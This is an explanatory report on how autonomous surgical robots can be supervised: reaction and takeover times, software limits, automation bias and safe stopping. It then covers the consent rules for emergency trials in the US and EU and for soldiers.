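When a supervisor must approve each step, the robot waits, so the supervisor's reaction time doesn't matter. But approvals take time, as they did when STAR operated on live pigs. A robot could save some of that time by waiting only before actions that are hard to undo, which in SRT-H's 17 tasks would be the six clips and two cuts. At ten seconds each, these eight approvals would add 80 seconds, a delay that matters little in a planned operation but may matter more when an artery is open.

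*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes continuous supervision as a large burden, because the supervisor must monitor the robot all the time and correctly predict its next movement. The paper studies a robot that instead estimates its own uncertainty and requests help when the estimate is high. This reduces the supervisor's burden, but the robot will not request help when it is wrong and its uncertainty estimate is low, which could happen with unusual anatomy.

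### How far an instrument travels during a takeover

An instrument moving at 50 mm per second reaches a blood vessel 5 mm away in a tenth of a second. If the supervisor takes one second to stop it, it could travel 50 mm. A stop button can protect tissue only if the instrument's speed is less than its distance from the tissue divided by the time the supervisor takes to stop it.

One second is an optimistic estimate of how long a surgeon would need to take over from an autonomous robot. No experiment appears to have measured this, so the best available figures come from self-driving cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by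 four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

Pressing a button is quicker than regaining control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to gain control of the car. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to gain control after pressing the button. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, drivers took an average of 3.98 seconds to make their first active input, and the slowest took 16.3 seconds.

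| Takeover time | Distance travelled at 50 mm per second | Highest speed that protects tissue 5 mm away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (assumed) | 50 mm | 5 mm per second |
| 1.14 seconds (manufacturers' average) | 57 mm | 4.4 mm per second |
| 2.72 seconds (average across studies) | 136 mm | 1.8 mm per second |
| 7.01 seconds (button press plus regaining control) | 351 mm | 0.7 mm per second |
| 16.3 seconds (a slow driver's first input) | 815 mm | 0.3 mm per second |

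Response times in driving are an imperfect guide to surgery. Many of the drivers were doing something else when the alarm sounded, while a surgeon may be watching with a finger on the stop button, and stopping an instrument is simpler than steering a car. But even the fastest human response to a simple signal takes about a fifth of a second, and the instrument would travel 10 mm in that time. Some people also respond much more slowly than average, so a speed limit based on the average would fail to protect some patients.

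The driving experiment closest to surgery used a da Vinci console to control a simulated car. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) asked 15 drivers to type a text message with their heads outside the console while the car drove itself. An alarm sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who was safely on the pavement in two of the four scenarios.

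In a study of automated driving, drivers took over in 2.8 seconds on average when they went on to hit something and in 2.7 seconds when they didn't, so reacting faster had no detectable effect on collisions. Understanding the scene may have mattered more. In the last two scenarios, drivers who correctly answered more questions about their surroundings had fewer collisions. In the two false alarms, 27% and 40% of the drivers failed to identify the automation as the cause. The sample was small and the drivers improved with practice, but the results suggest that a surgeon could take over from a robot promptly and still do the wrong thing.

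Better handovers can help people take control faster. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) reports that an interface that uses touch to return control in two phases cut the average takeover time from about 8.0 seconds to 4.4. In 4.4 seconds, a surgical instrument moving at 50 mm per second would still travel 220 mm.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint found that outcomes improve when a warning gives drivers somewhat more time than they need to take over, but worsen when it gives them far more, partly because a very early warning can look like a false alarm. Real systems may also warn too late. In tests of two production-style functions on real vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the warning came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

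### Limits that do not depend on reaction time

Software can check an instrument's position much faster than a person can. If an automatic stop took 20 milliseconds, an instrument moving at 50 mm per second would travel only 1 mm before stopping. Designers can therefore reduce the need for the supervisor to react quickly by building limits into the robot.

The simplest safeguard is a speed limit, but with a limit of 1.8 mm per second, a 100 mm movement takes nearly a minute instead of two seconds. A more practical rule would let the robot move quickly through open space but require it to slow down near tissue.

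A forbidden zone is a region that the software does not let the instrument enter. Navigated control, a system for skull surgery, applies this to a hand-held mill. Someone marks the nerves and vessels on a scan beforehand, and the system stops the mill at the edge of the permitted area. In one experiment, 14 medical students and recent graduates each milled one artificial skull bone with the system and another without it. Three injured a large vein without the system, while nobody injured anything with it. The result is encouraging, but with so few injuries the difference could be due to chance.

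The protective system lengthened the operation from 64 minutes to 100, mainly because the mill also stopped for technical reasons, such as the camera losing sight of it. Participants found these interruptions frustrating. With the system, they also answered fewer questions about the anatomy correctly (1.0 out of 3, compared with 1.6), although their awareness did not clearly decline on other measures.

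Forbidden zones will be harder to use in emergency abdominal surgery, where there may be no scan to mark and the organs move. If the software places a zone around the wrong tissue, the zone may give no protection or may block a movement needed to save the patient.

A force limit stops the robot from pushing or pulling too hard. It could keep a gripper from tearing inflamed bowel if the robot can measure or estimate the force at the instrument's tip. It offers little protection when the robot is using a sharp blade or an electrosurgical instrument, because both can cut the wrong tissue with very little force.

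Mandatory pauses make the robot wait at set points, for example before each cut, until someone confirms that it may continue. Of these limits, only the pauses can prevent a well-executed movement towards the wrong target. The others restrict where and how the robot moves, but do not distinguish the main bile duct from the gallbladder's duct. The rabbit robot's conditions for firing the current have the same weakness.

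A separate program can also monitor the robot for unsafe movements. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) tested such a monitor on two practice tasks. It scored 0.88 for moving blocks and 0.76 for suturing, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The average time left to react was 1.7 seconds for moving blocks and 57 milliseconds for suturing. Nobody can respond in 57 milliseconds, so a suturing alarm would have to stop the robot directly, and each false alarm would interrupt the operation.

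### Missing what is in plain view

A supervisor can look straight at an error and not notice it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people concentrating on one task overlook something unexpected in full view. In one experiment, 32 surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope to a target in a model of the head that contained a stray screw and a dangerously placed optic nerve. Twelve of the 17 who used an ordinary display noticed at least one hazard, compared with one of the 15 who had guidance drawn over the picture, although the group with guidance steered more accurately.

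The supervisor's workload may explain part of the effect. In another experiment, 73 surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation, some with guidance drawn over it and some without, and the guidance made no clear difference to what they noticed. Only 8% of those who also had to count instrument movements noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of the others. About 90% of both groups noticed a suture in the centre. A busy supervisor may therefore see the instrument tip but miss blood collecting in a corner.

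Hults and colleagues warn that many of these experiments used small samples and did not always establish that the object was unexpected. These limitations matter more for explaining why supervisors miss hazards than for the patient, who is harmed equally whatever the reason.

These tasks were short, while a supervisor may have to watch for hours. Evidence on how vigilance declines over time comes mainly from outside surgery. Levendovics and colleagues cite driving research showing that people monitor poorly during long periods of inactivity and tend to trust the automation too much. More reliable robots could make this worse because supervisors would see fewer failures. If a surgeon had to intervene in 1% of operations, one who supervised 200 operations a year would see about two failures.

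An automatic alarm can direct the supervisor's attention. *AI Enhanced Surgeons' Faster Responses To Intraoperative Bleeding In Laparoscopic Surgery* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a preclinical randomised trial of software that detects and tracks bleeding, and concludes that it helped surgeons respond faster. Such software helps surgeons notice bleeding, but they still have to judge what to do.

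### Approving a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. It can weaken supervision that relies on approval, because a supervisor who expects the robot to be right may approve a wrong plan after only a glance.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 difficult heart-surgery cases and could revise their ratings after seeing expert answers. They changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. The surgeons had mostly erred by accepting plausible but wrong reasoning. They were judging text without a patient on the table, so the results are weak evidence of how often they would approve a robot's wrong movement.

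In a stronger experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

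These percentages don't predict errors in practice, because the experimenters invented the suggestions and made many of them wrong. But a supervising surgeon would face a similar sequence, a long run of good plans followed by a bad one. The surgeon could mark the correct tube on the screen before seeing the robot's choice, and the software could then compare the two. This would make the approval more independent, though it would take a few seconds and some extra work.

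Emergencies probably increase the bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure make it more likely, and that countermeasures reduce it but don't reliably remove it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* adds that precise-looking numbers can make a recommendation seem more certain than it is. A message giving a 97.31% probability that a tube is safe to cut could discourage the check that the approval is meant to provide.

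### Losing the skill to take over

A surgeon who rarely operates by hand may be unable to finish an operation when a robot stops partway through. The cases left to the surgeon would also be unusually hard, because the robot would have completed the easy ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* sensibly proposes judging whether automation harms training by whether trainees still perform well without the guidance.

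The researchers who tested navigated control on artificial skulls also tested whether practising with it affects how much students learn. Twenty-one medical students practised the operation five times, 11 with the system and 10 without, and then all operated without it. Neither group injured a nerve or vessel in the final test, and the researchers found no significant effect on learning. A survey of 213 German surgeons had raised the concern that image guidance could erode skills, but only among inexperienced surgeons.

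This is reassuring about systems that guard a surgeon's hand, but it is weak evidence about robots that operate on their own, because the students held the mill throughout and made every movement themselves. Surgical skill takes a lot of practice, and someone who only watches a robot gets none. Hospitals could preserve skills by having supervisors regularly operate by hand or rehearse takeovers in a simulator, though it is unknown how much practice would be enough.

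### When stopping is not safe

A self-driving car can usually pull over and stop safely, but a surgical robot often has no reasonable fallback. Stopping does little harm if the robot has not yet touched the patient. With an artery half clipped, however, the bleeding continues and the motionless instrument may block the surgeon's access to the artery.

The safest response depends on what the robot is doing:

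- With its instruments in open space, it can stop and withdraw them.
- While holding healthy tissue, it should keep still without pulling, or release the tissue gently.
- While squeezing a bleeding vessel, it should usually keep its jaws closed until someone can place a clip.
- With a wire in a brain artery, it should stop pushing, since pulling back abruptly could also cause damage.

A single emergency stop that opens the jaws and withdraws the instruments would be right in the first case and possibly fatal in the third. The correct stop depends on what the robot is holding and how far the operation has progressed, and the phase predictor in the rabbit experiment failed to identify the operation's progress. When the robot cannot determine both, a supervisor has to choose, so the controls should offer more than one kind of stop. The robot should also be easy to remove by hand, because it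 may fail at the same time as every other control.

### Faults and lost connections

An operation on a pig shows why a robot needs a fallback even when a person is steering it. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms and a Separable Articulated Distal Interface*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) gave a veterinarian 18 minutes of simulator practice before a single gallbladder removal. The veterinarian used the robot to handle and dissect the gallbladder for 32.5 minutes, and people completed the remaining steps conventionally.

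The system was stalled for 3.7 of those minutes. The console kept sending commands, with no gap longer than 20 milliseconds, but the measured positions of both instrument tips did not change until the team restarted the software. The fault was on the patient's side of the system. The pig recovered and showed no abnormal signs over the next seven days.

A safety program that checked only whether commands were arriving would have found nothing wrong. To detect the fault, it would also have to compare the commands with the measured movements and raise an alarm when they disagreed. Even then, frozen readings could mean that the instruments have stopped or that the software has lost track of where they are. An autonomous robot would face the same problem, and if its policy relies on instrument positions, it could keep choosing movements based on outdated positions.

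The danger of such a stall depends on how fast the patient is bleeding. At the average rate of DARPA's test injury, an adult would lose about 60 ml of blood in 3.7 minutes. If a larger vessel were losing half a litre a minute, a figure chosen for illustration, an adult with five litres of blood would lose 1.85 litres in that time, more than a third of the total. In the second case, a person must be able to control the bleeding without waiting for a restart.

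The same robot had a delay of about 230 milliseconds between the commanded and actual movement of its instruments. A command took at most 8 milliseconds to become a new target for the robot, and the controller that moved the arms caused the rest of the delay, so a faster network would not fix it. If a stop command went through that controller, an instrument moving at 50 mm per second could travel another 11.5 mm.

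Network delay counts twice in remote supervision, because the image has to reach the supervisor and the command has to travel back. With a delay of 100 milliseconds each way, an instrument moving at 50 mm per second would travel 10 mm before the command arrived. This is serious for a surgeon who steers every movement, and *Autonomous Surgical Robotics at Task and Subtask Levels* names delay as the main reason that remote surgery had not become routine. For someone who only supervises, network delay matters less than the seconds it takes to assume control, and it hardly matters if the robot waits for approval.

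A lost connection is a bigger problem for a supervisor than a slow one. When the connection fails, a robot that needs remote approval must either wait or continue without approval, and its designers have to decide which in advance. Waiting is reasonable before the first incision but may be the worse choice once the robot has opened an artery, so either the robot on its own or someone at the patient's side should at least be able to control the bleeding.

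### A medic as supervisor

In the MASH programme, the person beside the robot would be a medic, not a surgeon. A medic could notice an arm that has stopped moving or a sudden fall in blood pressure, but would find it much harder to judge whether a clip is on the right artery. If the robot failed, most medics could do little more than replace lost blood.

Research on other robots suggests that inexperienced supervisors also decide differently when to step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared when novices and more experienced operators intervened to help a moving robot. Novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stalling or coming close to an obstacle, and the timing of their interventions differed significantly from the other groups'. Familiarity with the robot let operators give it more time to solve a problem by itself.

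An experienced operator's patience may not help in surgery, where the patient can lose blood during the wait. But a novice's reliance on obvious signs is a problem when the most dangerous errors look normal. The robot would have to signal its faults with clear alarms, each paired with an action the medic can carry out, such as replacing a tool or pressing a control that keeps a clamp closed.

A remote surgeon could help the medic understand what has gone wrong. The surgeon could also steer the robot if the arms still worked and the connection was good enough, but neither is certain on a battlefield. After a stall like the one in the pig operation, a medic might be able to restart the software, but would also need a way to slow the bleeding for the minutes the restart takes.

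## Consent when the patient cannot give it

Informed consent is a patient's free agreement to a treatment after learning what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. Before a planned operation, a patient can ask who will supervise the robot and refuse if the answer is unconvincing. When a patient is unconscious and cannot consent, the conditions for giving accepted treatment are fairly easy to meet, but those for experimental treatment are much stricter.

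### What a patient should know before planned surgery

The surgeon should first explain which tasks the robot performs by itself. The patient also needs to know who supervises the robot, whether that person is in the room or watching several operations from elsewhere, and whether they could finish the operation by hand.

A success rate can mislead without its context. If a robot had SRT-H's record, the surgeon could truthfully say that it had never failed, but an honest explanation would add that the record consisted of eight operations on excised pig organs that people had prepared. The patient should also hear whether the developers have retrained the software since the tests.

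Finally, the patient needs to know whether a surgeon could do the operation instead. The patient loses little by refusing the robot if a surgeon at the same hospital can operate a week later. But if the nearest surgeon is hundreds of miles away, the patient may agree because there is no other choice, however well the robot was explained.

### What patients want to know

The best evidence on patients' views of such robots comes from *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026). The researchers contacted 572 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, and interviewed 50 of them by video between April and July 2025. Twenty-three of those interviewed knew that a surgeon had used a robot in their operation. Each interview began with a short introduction to today's robots and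 to semi-autonomous ones in development, followed by 32 open questions and seven closed ones. The researchers then coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

Overall, 56% of participants were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. Fewer were willing when the question specified what the robot would control: 43% for the instruments (46% in the paper's abstract) and 14% for decisions that could leave the patient disabled. Participants were also more willing to let a robot take part in an appendectomy than in brain surgery.

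The participants chose from a list of 18 kinds of information they might need before deciding. The table shows nine of them.

| Information | Share who needed it |
|---|---|
| How the surgical team will use the robot | 98% |
| The risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robot-assisted surgery | 86% |
| Evidence that semi-autonomous robots work | 78% |
| Whether the patient's data will help train the robot | 76% |
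| How the surgeon will deal with a system failure | 74% |
| Alternatives to the robot | 74% |
| How often this robot has done the operation | 70% |
| What the hospital or surgeon pays the manufacturer | 22% |

Wu and colleagues found four themes in the interviews:

- Patients wanted consent to be thorough, because it was how they kept control over their own bodies. Some compared the robot to a trainee, whose part in an operation they would also expect to hear about.
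- They saw new risks, including software faults, power cuts, hacking and badly trained teams.
- They relied on their relationship with the surgeon and wanted the surgeon to oversee the robot. Some feared that surgeons would lose the skill to take over.
- They saw benefits, such as greater precision, less tired surgeons and better access to surgery in remote places.

Every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present, but the robots for bleeding and stroke are meant to make that unnecessary. Participants also did not want to be among the first people a robot operated on. Someone has to be first, and an unconscious patient, unlike one who is awake, cannot decline.

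The study probably overstates willingness somewhat. It took place at one hospital, fewer than one in ten of the people contacted took part, and the introduction to the questions listed several benefits of the robots. It is a more reliable guide to what patients want to know than to how many would agree.

### Presumed consent and its limits

When a patient is unconscious and nobody authorized to decide for them is available, doctors give emergency treatment under presumed consent, the assumption that a reasonable person would agree to it. *Clinical equipoise and ethical challenges in expanding endovascular stroke thrombectomy practice* (Wadhwa, McNeil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Academy of Neurology endorsed presumed consent in 2022 for proven stroke treatments, including thrombectomy.

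Presumed consent is a guess about what the patient would want, and it is safe when almost everyone would want the same thing. If 95% of people would accept a treatment, the guess is wrong for one patient in 20. If only the 56% who told Wu and colleagues that they were highly willing would accept a semi-autonomous robot, the guess would be wrong for nearly half. The respondents were not imagining an emergency, and far more of them would presumably accept a robot if the alternative were bleeding to death, though that is also a guess.

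The presumption of consent can weaken for drastic treatments, even established ones. *Preference and Values of Stroke Interventions, Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* found that most respondents accepted thrombectomy without consent, but that they were more sceptical about removing part of the skull to relieve pressure on the brain.

A trial is meant to produce knowledge for others as well as to help the patient, and it may assign the treatment at random. Someone who would want any treatment that might save them might still object to being enrolled in one.

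Doctors could avoid the problem by using the robot only as a last resort, outside any trial. This might be right for a single patient, but it is a bad way to find out whether a treatment works. Many emergency treatments became standard without proper trials, and according to the FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), later trials showed some of them to be ineffective or harmful.

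### The United States exception, condition by condition

Since 1996, United States rules have allowed some emergency trials to enrol patients without consent. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), which introduced the exception, calls it narrow. An institutional review board, the committee that must approve research on people, has to find that every condition holds, and a doctor with no part in the trial has to agree. The current text, in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, sets these conditions:

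1. The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and only a trial can show whether the new treatment is safe and effective.
2. Consent is not feasible. The patients are too ill to give it, treatment has to start before a legal representative could give it, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify future patients in advance.
3. Taking part offers the prospect of direct benefit. Animal and other preclinical studies must support this, and the risks must be reasonable given the patients' condition and what standard treatment offers.
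4. Researchers could not practicably carry out the trial without the waiver.
5. The trial plan defines the therapeutic window, the time within which the treatment can still work. Researchers commit to trying to reach a legal representative in that time and, if feasible, asking for consent.
6. The board approves a consent form and procedure for the cases where someone can consent, and a procedure for letting relatives object.
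7. Researchers consult the communities involved, publish their plans before the trial and their results afterwards, and have an independent committee monitor the data. If they cannot reach a legal representative, they try to ask another family member whether they object.

Researchers must also tell the patient about the trial as soon as feasible. If the patient is still incapacitated, they must tell a representative or relative instead. Whoever is told can end the patient's participation at any time without the patient losing other care. If the patient dies before anyone is told, researchers should still tell the family.

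The makers of a robot would need a separate FDA application for such a trial, even if they already had permission to test the same robot on consenting patients. Researchers could not enrol pregnant women or prisoners under the exception if the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes ARPA-H, paid for the trial.

The FDA interprets the condition on existing treatment broadly. It counts a treatment as unsatisfactory if few patients survive with it, if it works too slowly, or if it is hard to deliver where patients need it. It gives the need for surgery as one example of a limitation. An operation that works well in a city hospital can therefore be unsatisfactory for someone who cannot reach such a hospital.

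The condition on direct benefit requires only a prospect of benefit, not proof. The FDA accepts that even small pilot studies of a device can meet this condition, so an unconscious patient could in principle be the first person an autonomous robot operates on. That would be a poor choice if a planned operation on a patient who can consent would test the same skills. The FDA expects the earliest drug trials to use people who can consent, and the same reasoning applies to robots.

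### What community consultation can do

Researchers have to consult both the people who live where the trial will take place and the people most at risk of the condition. The FDA distinguishes this consultation from public disclosure, which only gives people information. People who are consulted can respond, and the review board has to consider what they said before it decides on the trial.

Community consultation does not replace consent. The FDA says that a community cannot consent on behalf of its members. Consultation can still change a trial, for instance if people object to a remote supervisor but would accept one at the bedside. Researchers testing a surgical robot would have to tell people plainly that software chooses the movements, and explain who could take over if it failed.

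According to *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial*, nobody knows how well the usual consultation methods of meetings, advertisements and telephone surveys reach the people at risk. Relias Media's *Ethics of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Research* describes a study in which fewer than half of the trials run under the exception reported consultation and disclosure. Some of the others may have done both and left them out of the published paper, but outsiders cannot check this.

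### The European rule and the Declaration of Helsinki

Article 68 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) governs emergency trials of devices. The comparison below uses the article as adopted in 2017, though the European Union has since amended the regulation and its latest consolidated version dates from July 2026. The World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research, the Declaration of Helsinki (current version 2024), also covers patients who cannot consent.

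| | United States exception | European Article 68 | Declaration of Helsinki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Reasonable given the condition, standard treatment and likely benefit | Minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment | The importance of the research must outweigh its risks and burdens |
| If no legal representative is available in time | Researchers try to ask another relative whether they object | Researchers may proceed if they know of no earlier objection by the patient | Researchers may proceed if the research cannot wait, the plan gives reasons and an ethics committee has approved it |
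| Community | Consultation and public disclosure | No condition in Article 68 | Researchers should engage with communities before, during and after the research |
| Afterwards | Researchers inform the patient or family, who can end participation | Researchers seek consent to continue, and anyone who refuses can object to the use of the data | Researchers seek consent to remain in the research |

For a surgical robot, the most important difference is the limit on risk. A robot's makers can argue that a large risk is reasonable when the patient would otherwise probably die. Showing that the robot adds only minimal risk to standard treatment is much harder, because that takes a large number of operations. Europe would therefore probably allow such a trial only after the robot had operated on many people who could consent.

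The right to end participation has limited value once the robot has finished operating, because the patient can refuse further tests and visits but cannot undo the surgery. In Europe, the patient can still object to the use of the data.

### One stroke patient, two hospitals

Suppose an unconscious woman arrives at a hospital with a clot in a large brain artery, and nobody can reach her family. A trial is testing a robot that performs thrombectomy by itself. In one version of the case, the hospital has a thrombectomy team on duty. In the other, the nearest team is three hours away.

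At the first hospital, the case for a waiver is weak because thrombectomy is a proven treatment and the team can start at once. The robot's makers could argue that thrombectomy may still be "unsatisfactory" in the FDA's sense, since many patients remain disabled afterward. But they would also have to explain why the robot might do better, and there is no reason to expect that from a robot designed to match a specialist.

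The second hospital can offer only transfer and, for some patients, a clot-dissolving drug that often fails on large clots. Transfer would give this woman access to specialist thrombectomy, but the delay would make the treatment less effective. *Patient and proxies' attitudes towards deferred consent in randomised trials* reports that patients lose 6% of their chance of a good outcome with each hour of delay during the first six hours.

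Suppose her chance of a good outcome is 45% if a specialist treats her immediately, and each hour of delay removes 6% of the remaining chance. After a three-hour transfer, her chance would be 45% × 0.94³, or about 37%. A robot that gave her a 40% chance would therefore be worse than a specialist at the same hospital but better than transferring her to one. The 45% and 40% figures are invented, but any robot slightly worse than a specialist would be the better option if the transfer took long enough.

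The comparison group also has to differ. Researchers may assign treatments at random only while experts are uncertain which is better, a state called equipoise. Wadhwa and colleagues describe how stroke trials lost equipoise in 2015, after a Dutch trial of 500 patients showed that thrombectomy worked. Several other trials then stopped early because their control groups were not receiving it. So a trial at the second hospital could compare the robot with prompt transfer, but it could not leave patients untreated when a transfer was possible. If remote-controlled thrombectomy became available there first, the trial would have to compare the robot with that.

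The second hospital still has to meet the other conditions. Some stroke patients are awake and can consent, and the FDA expects researchers to enrol only these patients if the results would also apply to those who cannot. Wadhwa and colleagues report that patients who can consent tend to have milder strokes, so their recovery may be a poor guide to how other patients would recover. But the robot's ability to steer a wire through an artery may not depend much on whether the patient can consent. Researchers could therefore do much of the technical testing with consenting patients first, leaving less to test in a trial under the waiver.

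The trial would, however, be safer at the first hospital, which has specialists who could take over if the robot tore an artery. The second may have nobody who has ever treated such a tear. The trial could send a specialist to stand by there, but that specialist could then do the thrombectomy by hand, so it would no longer be true that no satisfactory treatment was available. Remote supervision avoids this problem only if the specialist could rescue the patient from a distance but could not do the whole procedure that way. It would be sensible to test the robot on consenting patients at the first hospital until rescues were rare, and only then seek a waiver at the second.

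Under the European rule, whether the robot qualifies at the second hospital depends on what "standard treatment" of the patient's condition means in Article 68. If it means thrombectomy by a specialist, the robot has to meet the same standard in both hospitals. If it means the treatment this patient would otherwise get, including the three-hour transfer, the robot has a better chance of qualifying.

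### Refusals and relatives

Some people have made their wishes known in advance. The FDA advises emergency workers to look, as time permits, for a medical bracelet or wallet card, and to ask any relative who is present. Article 68 requires the researcher to certify that they know of no earlier objection, but this protects patients less if nobody looks for one. Few people carry a card that covers surgery by autonomous robots, so consultation should include a simple way to opt out.

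A patient who is awake but too ill to consent can still refuse, and the FDA says that researchers must honour the refusal. A stroke can damage language so badly that a "no" is unreliable, but respecting a doubtful refusal is usually the safer mistake, since the patient then receives ordinary care. This argument is stronger at a hospital with a thrombectomy team. Where the robot is the only treatment within reach, honouring a refusal may lead to the patient's death, as it can when someone refuses a blood transfusion.

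A legally authorised representative can consent or refuse for the patient. Under the United States exception, a family member who is not the representative can only object, but if they object before treatment starts, the researchers must not enrol the patient. The researchers do not have to spend the whole therapeutic window trying to reach relatives by telephone, because the treatment works less well the later it starts.

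The case is harder if the woman's daughter calls back to object while the robot has a wire in her mother's brain artery. The rule lets her withdraw her mother from the trial at any time, but stopping then could do harm. The trial plan should therefore list the points at which an objection can take effect. The robot might finish withdrawing the wire and make no further attempt, and doctors would then arrange a transfer. During surgery for bleeding, the team might have to keep an artery clamped until a surgeon could take over. If no surgeon is available, an objection can come too late to affect anything except the later tests and the use of the data.

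Relatives may also misjudge what the patient would want. *Intensive care unit patients' opinion on enrollment in clinical research* surveyed 208 pairs of patients and legal representatives. Nearly three-quarters of the patients said they would want to join a study, but the representatives' answers agreed poorly with the patients' answers. A relative's objection still protects the patient from an unwanted experiment, but it is weaker evidence of the patient's wishes than it looks.

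### Soldiers

The MASH programme is intended to treat wounded soldiers, and research on soldiers must meet requirements beyond the FDA's. Section 980 of title 10 of the United States Code bars the Department of Defense from paying for experiments on people without advance consent. A legal representative can give that consent if the research is meant to benefit the subject. The Secretary of Defense can waive the consent requirement for a specific project that may directly benefit the subject and that develops a medical product the armed forces need.

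This law applies based on who funds the research, so it would also cover civilians in a trial that DARPA paid for. AAHRPP's *Element II.4*, a standard for accrediting research ethics programmes, lists the law alongside the FDA's rules for emergency research. *Waiver of Informed Consent Requirements in Research Planned for Emergency Settings* (2007), a University of Alabama at Birmingham policy, accordingly requires a waiver from the Secretary of Defense where one applies, as well as the usual approval.

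The armed forces could instead ask soldiers for consent before deployment. They know who will deploy, which weakens the claim that researchers cannot identify future patients. However, if one deployed soldier in 1,000 suffered the kind of wound the robot treats, a trial with 50 patients would need consent from about 50,000 soldiers. The FDA accepts that a rare event can make advance consent impracticable, but it may be feasible for the military, which already briefs every soldier before deployment.

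The more serious problem is whether a soldier can refuse freely. Commanders influence promotions, assignments and leave, and soldiers are trained to follow orders. Defense Department policy forbids superiors to influence a subordinate's decision about joining a study, but a soldier may still feel pressure when the rest of the unit is signing in the same room. An independent doctor could ask each soldier in private and keep the answer from the commander. DARPA also hopes the system could return some soldiers to duty, which gives the military an interest in the result that does not always match the patient's.

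Waiving consent altogether does not solve the problem of consent for wounded soldiers, because it removes their chance to refuse. A relative at home is unlikely to be reachable within the hour that a bleeding patient may have. Article 67 of the EU Medical Device Regulation partly addresses the problem by letting member states keep additional rules for people doing mandatory military service.

### How people judge research without consent

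People generally accept emergency research without consent, but their support depends on what the patient stands to gain. *The acceptability of delayed consent for prehospital emergency care research* surveyed nearly 700 people in the Western Cape province of South Africa. The table shows how many agreed that researchers could enrol patients without permission in various circumstances.

| Circumstance | Agreed | Disagreed |
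|---|---|---|
| The patient cannot give permission and nobody else can speak for them | 51% | 25% |
| The study offers the patient direct benefit | 69% | 14% |
| The study offers no direct benefit but could help others | 44% | 31% |
| The condition is life-threatening and the study could improve future treatment | 73% | 11% |

Respondents gave similar answers about taking part themselves. The results support the direct-benefit condition in the United States exception, since approval fell below half when there was no direct benefit.

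Surveys about imagined trials may not predict what people think after a real one. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of people from a trial of plasma for bleeding patients. The researchers knew of few earlier surveys of people enrolled in trials without consent, and of none about bleeding from injuries.

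*Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* describes a survey after a trial of a heart-lung machine for people whose hearts had stopped. The trial is a more useful comparison for surgery because the treatment was invasive and many of the patients died. The researchers sent 38 questionnaires to survivors and relatives, including bereaved relatives. Of the 32 people who replied, 81% supported enrolling patients without prior consent. But most of the people approached had already agreed in writing to follow-up research, so those who resented the trial were probably under-represented.

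People more readily support waiving consent when the risk is low. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial of the PulsePoint* reports that fewer than 4% of 187 online respondents raised concerns about the waiver when consulted on a trial of a phone app that calls bystanders to a cardiac arrest. Such an alert has little in common with abdominal surgery by a machine, and none of these surveys asked about autonomous robots. The people Wu and colleagues interviewed were wary of an autonomous robot even when they would have had time to refuse it.

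### Who should bear the risk

The case for waiving consent is strongest where care is worst, so the first people to undergo robotic emergency surgery without consenting may be those who live in poor or remote areas. They did not choose to be without a specialist, and using their lack of care to justify experimenting on them could disadvantage them further. If the robot succeeds, wealthier hospitals may also buy it first.

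The reply is that excluding these patients is also unfair. They have the most to gain from a robot that works, and a trial confined to well-equipped hospitals would not show whether it works in theirs. Wadhwa and colleagues make a similar point about stroke trials that enrol only patients who can consent. Such trials leave out many of the sickest patients, so doctors must treat them using results from healthier ones. The Declaration of Helsinki now requires researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable groups against the harms of including them.

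This reply is convincing only if the people who take the risk also stand to benefit. A trial would meet this condition much better if the hospitals that tested the robot kept it, provided it worked, than if they lost it when the funding ended. The Declaration requires sponsors and researchers to plan for such access before a trial begins, while the United States exception only requires researchers to report the results to the communities and describe who took part.

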